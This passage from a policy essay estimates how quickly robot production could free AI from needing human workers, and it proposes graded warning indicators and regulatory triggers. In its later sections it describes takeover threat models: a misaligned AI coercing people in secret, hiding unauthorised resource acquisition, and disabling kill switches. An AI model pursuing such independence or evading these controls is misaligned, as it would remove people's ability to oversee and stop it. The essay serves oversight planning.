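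Lee also contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Figure AI tested battery life publicly in May 2026, when it livestreamed three Figure 03 robots taking turns to sort parcels at its headquarters. One worked while two charged, according to Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026). The three robots handled more than 30,000 parcels in the first day.

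Figure AI then held a ten-hour contest between the robots and an intern with no training for the job. The intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots 12,732. Over the full ten hours, including his meal and rest breaks, he averaged 2.79 seconds per parcel and the robots 2.83. If his breaks took an hour, he averaged about 2.5 seconds while working. Soha's *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng* reported that the robots swapped places about once an hour. It also quoted Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, who said the technology wasn't ready for real use because the robots placed some parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and dropped others.

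Even at close to human speed, it took three robots to keep one position filled around the clock, so each covered about 1.4 full-time jobs. Without charging breaks, one robot would cover four. Better software can't do much about the charging breaks, but larger batteries, quick battery swaps or a power cable could.

Lee also accepts that reliability matters less if AI needs few robots. He said that if a thousand humanoids were enough, an AI could manage even if they broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But he thinks it would need far more than a thousand, and somebody or something would still have to make the repairs.

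### Why the software might improve quickly

Most recent progress in robots has come from AI rather than better motors or joints, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. Some of it comes from AI that companies didn't design for robots. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had become fairly reliable at a limited set of robot-dog programming tasks, though the company had made no concerted effort to improve their robotics skills.

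AI systems are also starting to do the work of robotics engineers. Ars Technica's *AI coding agents can autonomously direct robot training* (2026) describes coding agents that ran a laboratory of robot arms and taught them to cut zip ties and insert graphics processors into circuit boards. The agents reset each task, checked the results, read research papers and rewrote the training code. If this worked for thousands of tasks, the supply of engineers would no longer limit how fast robots learned, though each attempt would still take time on a physical arm.

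Companies can buy some of the missing data. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure AI plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Recordings of people had already raised the success rate in its household trials.

A better model improves many machines at once only if their owners can use it. In October 2026, the startups Physical Intelligence and Generalist opened waiting lists for companies that want to run the startups' models on their own robots. Figure AI has talked only about selling its software with its own humanoids, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* points out. A breakthrough at Figure AI might improve a few thousand robots at first, while one at Physical Intelligence could spread to arms and vehicles from many makers.

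A survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, gives a reason to expect slower progress. Robots need more than a better model, because the model has to work with sensors, memory and control systems. A failed attempt can also make it impossible to continue the original plan. For example, a robot that drops a wafer box can't simply try again, as a chatbot can after a mistake.

Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that experts saw as promising long before it was useful. Capable coding agents followed GPT-3 about five years later. This is only an analogy, but the same interval after RT-2 would put the breakthrough in mid-2028, close to the date Epoch AI chose for its scenario.

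### A demand shock at the end of 2027

In Epoch AI's scenario, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Buyers would want almost unlimited numbers of them, and money would no longer limit production. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, without help from robots that build robots.

They expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by then, assuming it doubles every nine months. Counterpoint's newer count of just over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 fits this. That is about 64,000 a year, which would grow to about 230,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled at the same pace.

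One estimate of how much faster production could grow is based on earlier surges in demand. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after each surge began. The last column divides the figure for after the surge began by the figure for before.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
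| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They settle on a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the fastest and slowest cases. Doubling every nine months multiplies production by 2.5 each year. With the speed-up, that becomes 3.5 to 5.5, and three years at that rate would raise production from 200,000 robots a year to roughly 10 to 30 million.

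Denain and Rivière favor a lower estimate, because factories and parts would limit production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months. In the West, a new plant takes two years or more, but converting a car factory takes six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers and as much floor space as about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

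The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has between 20 and 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière's typical design includes six planetary reducers, of which manufacturers make about 3 million a year, and four cycloidal reducers, of which they make about 2 million. Either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought these reducers. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less scarce.

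Complicated hands would lower that limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Better software would also reduce the need for such hands, since Physical Intelligence has shown that simple grippers can do precise work. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need accuracy to within micrometers but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

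Denain and Rivière conclude that makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, so most of the robots would arrive in 2029 and 2030.

If production rose steadily from 200,000 a year to those rates, makers would build about 2 to 8 million humanoids in the three years. At 1.4 jobs each, the robots could do the work of roughly 3 to 11 million people. The top of that range just exceeds the low end of Cotra's guess for the AI production stack. But other industries would compete for the robots, and the estimate assumes that none breaks down and that each can do the job it is given.

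### Machines that would not have to wait for factories

Far more machines of other kinds already exist. If output of robot arms had followed its recent slow trend for the whole decade, makers would have built nearly 4 million. Amazon operates more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses. In Epoch's scenario, drone makers could produce 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030, because they don't depend on purpose-built factories.

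These totals overstate how much work existing robots could take over. Companies buy robot arms for particular jobs, so most are probably busy, and an arm that welds car doors two shifts a day has little time to spare. Better software would let its owner switch it to new tasks more cheaply and use its idle hours, but couldn't move it to a power station. Drones can inspect a transmission line but can't carry much, and Amazon's robots move shelves and bins that people or robot arms still have to fill.

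Ordinary vehicles such as trucks, loaders and excavators may be the largest group of existing machines that better software could automate, because they already do the physical work and need a person only to drive them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah, run by the company Actor, scooping material into a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. The page doesn't rule out a remote supervisor. Each vehicle also needs sensors and electronic controls, and fitting them can be slow, as Aurora's plan to add only 20 trucks a week shows.

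Most of the robots in Physical Intelligence's announcement received their commands over the internet from its data centers, and some had trouble with their connections. The company could deploy an improved model overnight to machines with a good connection, without starting a factory or shipping hardware that would give observers advance notice. A remote mine might have to wait for better networks or for models that run on the vehicle.

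### Which measures would move first

Epoch's timings imply a rough order of events after a breakthrough at the end of 2027.

| Measure | When it would probably move |
|---|---|
| Robot software in unfamiliar places | before the shock |
| Hours worked by existing vehicles, drones and arms | from early 2028 |
| Reducer orders and factory starts | from early 2028 |
| Output of new Chinese factories and converted Western ones | from the second half of 2028 |
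| Output of new Western factories | 2030 |
| Millions of humanoids at work | 2029 or 2030 |
| Workers per tonne, wafer or megawatt | after the robots start work |

Tests of control software would give the earliest warning, but only if they are good tests. Success rates on tasks that the developer chose can rise for years without any robot replacing a worker. It is more informative to measure how long a robot runs between requests for help in an unfamiliar place, and how its output there compares with the same robot's output under an expert operator. If the time between requests rose from four minutes to a full shift, the machines described above could start doing much more work almost at once.

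Reducer capacity and factory starts come later but are harder to fake, because they cost money. A sharp rise in planetary and cycloidal reducer production would show that suppliers expected large orders, and it would raise the limit on robot output before the robots were built. Production of both types has to rise, because a shortage of either would stop the assembly line. Planned capacity is weaker evidence. Agility Robotics has a factory designed for 10,000 humanoids a year that makes a few hundred, and reducer makers could expand to supply robot arms or robot dogs instead.

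Robot deployment and employment would lag behind the software improvement. A company would probably keep its workers while it tested the machines, and might hire more people to look after them, so jobs could hold steady through the first year of rapid installation. Official statistics would add a further delay, which is most of a year for American coal mines. If robots made in late 2029 replaced miners in 2030, the fall in worker-hours per ton might not appear in the statistics until late 2031, almost four years after the software improvement that caused it.

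## Turning the indicators into warnings and policy triggers

An indicator can give useful warning only if somebody collects it in time and somebody else has agreed beforehand to act on it. Several organizations collect figures on robots or on workers in parts of the AI production stack, but almost nobody has promised to act when those figures reach a certain level.

### Who counts what

The table lists the main regular sources and what each leaves out.

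| Collector | What it counts | How often | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research firms | humanoids shipped | every quarter or half-year | firms define humanoids differently |
| International Federation of Robotics | industrial robots installed and in use, by country | yearly | whether the robots replaced anyone |
| U.S. Census Bureau | share of American firms using AI, and sometimes robots | AI every two weeks, robots occasionally | how much labor the machines save |
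| U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | jobs by industry | monthly | why the number changed |
| Chinese government | industrial robots made | monthly | where the robots go and what they do |
| California's regulators | robotaxi rides, miles and stops for help | quarterly | remote and depot staff |
| Western Australia's government | workers at each mine, including contractors | yearly totals | staff in distant control rooms |

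Component makers disclose much less. Denain and Rivière think their estimates of global production of servo motors, screws and torque sensors are probably too low, because public data is scarce.

The most important figure that nobody publishes is the number of people the AI production stack needs, which Cotra asked for. Parts of that total are available. TSMC reports how many technicians it employs, US statisticians count power plant workers, and Western Australia counts everyone on its iron ore sites. But some of these sources count people and others count hours, and none includes the field engineers who repair chipmaking machines at their customers' fabs.

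Counting each industry's workers in proportion to the share of its output that AI uses would also give too low a number. If a mine employs 1,000 people and AI uses 1% of the ore, this method counts ten people, who could not run the mine. A better survey would ask every fab, power plant, data center and mine how many hours people worked, including contractors and remote staff, and how many people the site would need to run at its lowest possible output. The second answer would be a guess, but site managers can make a better one than anybody else.

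### What forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events. Epoch AI worked with Metaculus on a series of robotics questions, and the table shows some of the estimates as of mid-October 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can they build a personal computer? | February 2030 | 23 |
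| When can general-purpose robots build a small house? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will a country or organization launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| Will an army deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship at the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

The forecast date for the small house is close to mid-2032, Cotra's median for production parity. Parity would require machines to do far more than build a house, so these forecasters either expect slower progress than she does or expect the later steps to follow almost immediately.

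Forecasts can change before official statistics do. By June, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer...* had moved six months closer in four months, to August 2030. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*, the estimated chance of a general-purpose robot that learns from video and costs under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. But a few new accounts could shift an estimate based on 23 people, so a government should not make a legal duty depend on one.

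Most of these questions are about how many machines will be added. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers...* instead estimate how the number of Americans doing such work will change from 2025. No question in the Epoch AI series is about how many people AI needs.

### Safety rules and robot rules

Efforts to keep AI under control mostly concern how AI models behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seven capabilities that could help an AI escape control, including deception, evading oversight and making copies of itself. None of the seven involves robots. Copying comes closest, but the tests for it check whether a model can obtain computing power and install itself there, so a model could pass them all and still need people to run the power plant.

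Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to say when an AI becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures, but they identify three features of its surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI with permission to direct repair robots on a power grid would rate high on all three, so regulators could apply these criteria to physical automation.

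Some laws and company policies now address loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) names California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a U.S. Senate bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and the safety policies of some AI companies. As far as is publicly known, none ties an obligation to the number of robots or to how few people an industry needs. The legal texts put duties on developers, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), so they would not apply to a gearbox maker or a mining company. The Senate bill defines loss of control by the AI's conduct, such as ignoring instructions or resisting shutdown, so robots could take over the last power plant jobs without meeting that definition.

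The United States has adopted a strict robot rule for other reasons. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots. An FCC (2026) fact sheet cites national security, and the government's worries include hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes a case in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. A hostile AI might take over robots in the same way, so it matters how many machines can receive commands over a network, as well as how many their owners intend an AI to control.

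The FCC rule would be a poor source of data on AI's dependence on human labor. It covers humanoids and robot dogs, but also robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It leaves out robot arms fixed to the floor, road vehicles, trains and drones, which include most of the machines that already do heavy work without a person on board. Makers apply for approval by model, so the number of approvals doesn't show how many robots they sell or what the robots do. The rule could also reduce American humanoid sales without any change in what robots can do.

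The rule's domestic-content test is more promising. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts exceed 65% of the cost of its components, a share that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. Makers who want to qualify will have to trace the origin and cost of their parts. If the government also asked for suppliers' working hours, these records could help show how much human labor goes into each robot. The Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security can grant conditional approvals, and in return they could require makers to report yearly sales and remote-operator hours.

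Members of the U.S. Congress have also proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI. Such reports would be useful for office work but less useful for mines and power plants, where a company can shrink its workforce by not replacing retirees. Companies would also decide whether AI had caused a layoff, and the reports would not cover Taiwanese fabs or Australian mines.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published a much more ambitious proposal called Plan A. The United States and China would agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and would verify the agreement by monitoring large data centers. In the future that Plan A describes, robots build apartment blocks in the 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. But the plan's limits apply to computing power. Nations would use them to hold economic growth to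 one doubling a year, close to the fastest growth that Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect when robots first take over physical work. The cap would therefore do little to delay the end of AI's dependence on human labor.

Plan A would replace AI's dependence on human labor with a deliberate off switch. Data centers built after the deal would have kill switches controlled by the rival country, or would be located in third countries where either side could destroy them. These measures could protect people even after robots run the power plants, as long as no AI has disabled the switches or secretly built data centers. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

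### The parts of a trigger

A policy trigger needs a measure, a threshold, someone to do the measuring, someone who must act, and a stated action. The table compares the FCC's rule with a set of warning levels for AI loss of control and with a simple alarm based on humanoid production, which is invented for illustration. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out the warning levels, adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats.

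| Part | FCC robot rule | Loss-of-control warning levels | Humanoid alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | type and origin of a robot model | documented AI behavior, such as deception | humanoids made per year |
| Threshold | foreign-made, mobile, connected, over 4.4 pounds | six levels, from 0 to 5 | 250,000 |
| Who measures | the maker certifies its own device | the authors' institute | a statistics agency |
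| Who must act | the FCC | no one specified | a robot safety regulator |
| Action | refuse approval | left to later publications | halt approval of new robot factories |

The warning levels are well designed in that an official can tell which one applies without guessing at an AI's intentions. Level 1 requires evidence only from laboratories, level 3 requires several similar incidents in real use, and level 5 means that control has failed and attempts to restore it don't work. But the levels don't oblige anyone to act, so a warning may lead only to news coverage. The FCC rule is cruder, but a company that ignores it can't legally sell its new robots.

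### How much notice an alarm would give

An alarm leaves time to respond only if production takes time to grow after the alarm sounds. Forethought explains that robots should leave more time than software does. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even after perfecting the design.

Suppose a warning is issued when makers are building humanoid robots at a rate of 250,000 a year, and the government wants to act before the rate reaches a million. Production would have to double twice to reach a million, which takes 12 months if it doubles every six months and 20 months if it doubles every ten.

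In general, if production doubles every *D* months, the notice in months is

*D* × log₂(*N* ÷ *A*) − *L*

where *A* is the rate that sets off the alarm, *N* is the rate that the government wants to act before, and *L* is the delay before anyone sees the figures. Counterpoint's count for July to September 2026 reached the Chinese press in December, about four months after the middle of that quarter. Taking four months for *L* leaves 8 months' notice in the fast case and 16 in the slower one.

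The last column of the table shows the formula worked in reverse, giving the production rate at which the warning would have to come to leave two full years for action.

| Doubling time | From 250,000 to a million a year | Notice after the reporting delay | Alarm that leaves two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 8 months | 39,000 a year |
| 10 months | 20 months | 16 months | 144,000 a year |
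| 13 months | 26 months | 22 months | 225,000 a year |

The bottom row follows a Bank of America forecast reported by Fortune (2026), in which annual shipments grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. In the top row, the warning should already have come, because shipments ran at about 44,000 a year in the first half of 2026 and 64,000 a year in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint's figures. Starting from the third-quarter rate, production would reach 250,000 a year around August 2027 if it doubled every six months, and around April 2028 if it doubled every ten.

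With production doubling every six months, the total for the past twelve months is only about 54% of the current yearly rate. If the agency based its alarm on twelve-month totals, the alarm would sound about five months later than one based on the current rate, and most of the notice would be lost.

Passing a new law can easily take longer than any of these periods. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The FCC acted far faster on foreign-produced robots because Congress had passed the underlying law years earlier. Government agencies issued their security findings on July 27, 2026, and the FCC listed the robots the next day, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). A policy trigger for robots would similarly need legal powers in place before the warning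 came.

Even rules that take effect quickly work better on future machines than on existing ones. The ban on new foreign robot models took effect immediately, but models approved earlier may be exempt. Pillsbury notes that when the FCC wanted to stop sales of foreign military-grade drones it had already approved, it had to publish a proposal first. Removing a million robots from workplaces that relied on them would be much harder than refusing to approve a new model.

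Factory construction creates a second delay. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, though an urgent project could take six to nine. If production were doubling every six months, many of the factories needed to make a million robots a year would already be under construction when annual production reached 250,000 and set off the alarm. A halt on new factories would not stop those, so an alarm based on groundbreakings would give more notice than one based on finished robots.

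Gearbox supply could slow humanoid production for a while, since suppliers currently make enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. If suppliers started adding capacity much faster than that, a regulator could treat it as a warning before humanoid production had risen.

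Producing a million humanoids a year would not by itself make AI independent. If production had doubled every six months up to that point, makers would have built about 720,000 in total. At 1.4 jobs each, the rate implied by Figure AI's parcel-sorting test, these robots could do the work of about a million people. The low end of Cotra's guess for the AI production stack is ten million. Reaching that would take roughly another 20 months if production kept doubling at the same pace. The total notice could therefore be closer to two and a half years, but only if robot arms, vehicles and drones did not take over much of the work first.

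### Objections and replies

Companies would have an incentive to stay just under any threshold. If a rule counted only two-legged robots, makers could switch to wheels. The FCC's definition shows how much wording matters, since it excludes a robot arm bolted to the floor but may cover a similar arm on a mobile base. A regulator can make avoidance harder by counting several things at once. A maker that relabeled its robots would still need to buy reducers for them and report its revenue. Private companies are harder to check than listed ones such as Unitree, which now has to publish accounts. Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported that Unitree's prospectus showed humanoid sales of 867.8 million yuan in 2025.

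An alarm could also sound for harmless reasons. Humanoid sales might pass 250,000 a year because families bought cheap companions, or because theme parks wanted performers. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally...* (2024), a group of 23 forecasters estimated in October 2025 that makers would sell about 3.5 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Those sales alone would set off a simple alarm, although household robots could matter too if a software update let their owners reassign them to factories.

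Combining indicators reduces false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20% chance of sounding when nothing is wrong and an 80% chance of sounding when AI really is becoming independent of human labor. If the alarm requires two of the three, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10% and the chance of catching the real change rises to about 90%. Real indicators would do less well because their errors are related. For example, a craze for toy humanoids would raise both shipments and reducer orders. It is therefore best to pair a production figure with an indicator that fails for different reasons, such as maintenance hours in fabs.

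Policymakers must choose between acting on weak evidence and acting late, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Early action may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For physical automation, the first useful action is to count workers, which costs the government little even if the warning turns out to be false.

National rivalry is a harder problem. Chinese companies ship at least 95% of the world's humanoid robots, so an American limit on robot factories would barely affect world production. Each government also fears falling behind the other. Reuters describes the new American robot restrictions as part of a wider trade and technology dispute in which Beijing has responded with export curbs and sanctions. The forecast of a 60% chance of a $500 billion robot project suggests governments are more likely to speed up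 production than restrain it.

Still, a country can act alone to require independent safety tests before an AI directs robots in its own fabs, power plants and data centers, and to ensure that people there can take over. Kokotajlo favors starting with domestic rules and then inviting China to match them. A shared count of workers would be easier to agree on than a production limit, because neither side would have to give up any robots. The count would have to include Taiwan's fabs and Australia's mines, since AI would still depend on human labor if even one link in the supply chain needed many people.

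Automation is also valuable, since robots can take over work that kills miners and line workers and could make housing, energy and goods much cheaper. A trigger that stopped robot production would give up those benefits to guard against an AI that might never turn hostile. The danger comes from a misaligned AI that controls the machines and no longer needs people, so a trigger can instead restrict how the robots are controlled. Robots in a power plant might run on software that the plant's owner can switch off locally, with no connection to the AI systems that the plant supplies with electricity. The plant could also keep a trained human crew, as an airline keeps pilots who can fly without the autopilot. The crew would cost money every year, and companies would press to drop it after several years without needing it.

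AI might end its dependence on human labor, or no longer need to end it, without many robots. It could coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, or it could develop tiny self-replicating machines. A warning based on robot numbers would miss both cases, and officials might wrongly take the lack of a warning as proof of safety.

Cotra suggests asking what steps a misaligned AI would take toward self-sufficiency and watching for signs of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning signs include an AI acquiring resources without permission, which covers recruiting people to help it. Unexplained payments to contractors or orders for laboratory equipment would also be worth watching for. These signs would be much harder to measure than robot shipments, and a very capable AI would try to hide them. Safeguards on the AI itself should therefore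 be in place before the robot indicators trigger a warning.

### A graded design

The table illustrates how the indicators could work together. Its numbers are round guesses that an agency would have to test.

| Level | Evidence | Who must act | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanoid output passes 40,000 a year | Statistics agencies | Count the people who run fabs, power plants, data centers and key mines, every quarter |
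| 2 | Any two of: humanoid output passes 250,000 a year; reducer output doubles within a year; robots in unfamiliar workplaces run a full shift without asking for help | AI and robot safety regulators | Require companies to report which machines their AI controls and how many hours people support them |
| 3 | Human maintenance hours per machine-hour fall by half in two links of the stack, with steady output | The same regulators, under powers granted in advance | Allow AI to direct robots at those sites only after independent safety tests, and require crews able to take over |
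| 4 | One link runs for a month without people, or the count of people AI needs falls below a million | Heads of government | Stop removing people from the remaining links until governments agree that the AI is safe |

Humanoid output has already passed level 1, according to the two-year calculation. The action at that level costs little, and every later level depends on it, because nobody can tell whether maintenance hours have halved without knowing the starting number.

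Level 2 combines measures of robot hardware with a measure of robot software, so a sales boom in robots that can do little would not trigger it unless reducer output also doubled. Level 2 could miss a sudden software improvement that put existing robot arms and trucks to work. An agency could cover that case by moving straight to level 2 if robots passed the full-shift test at several sites that their makers had not chosen.

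Levels 3 and 4 depend on how many people have been removed from the work. These figures are harder to inflate but arrive late, possibly years after the software improved. The duty to obtain safety tests therefore begins at level 3, when at least some links would still need large crews. Fabs could supply earlier evidence by repeating the weekend test with nobody inside and remote helpers disconnected. The level 4 line is set at a million people, far above the few thousand Cotra thinks a hostile AI might manage to coerce, because counts will contain errors and each later tenfold drop could come faster than the one before.

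A government should also decide in advance how a level ends. If one level-2 reading fell back for a year, the reporting duties could lapse. The level-1 count should continue regardless, because a gap in the record could fall in the years when the number of people changed most.
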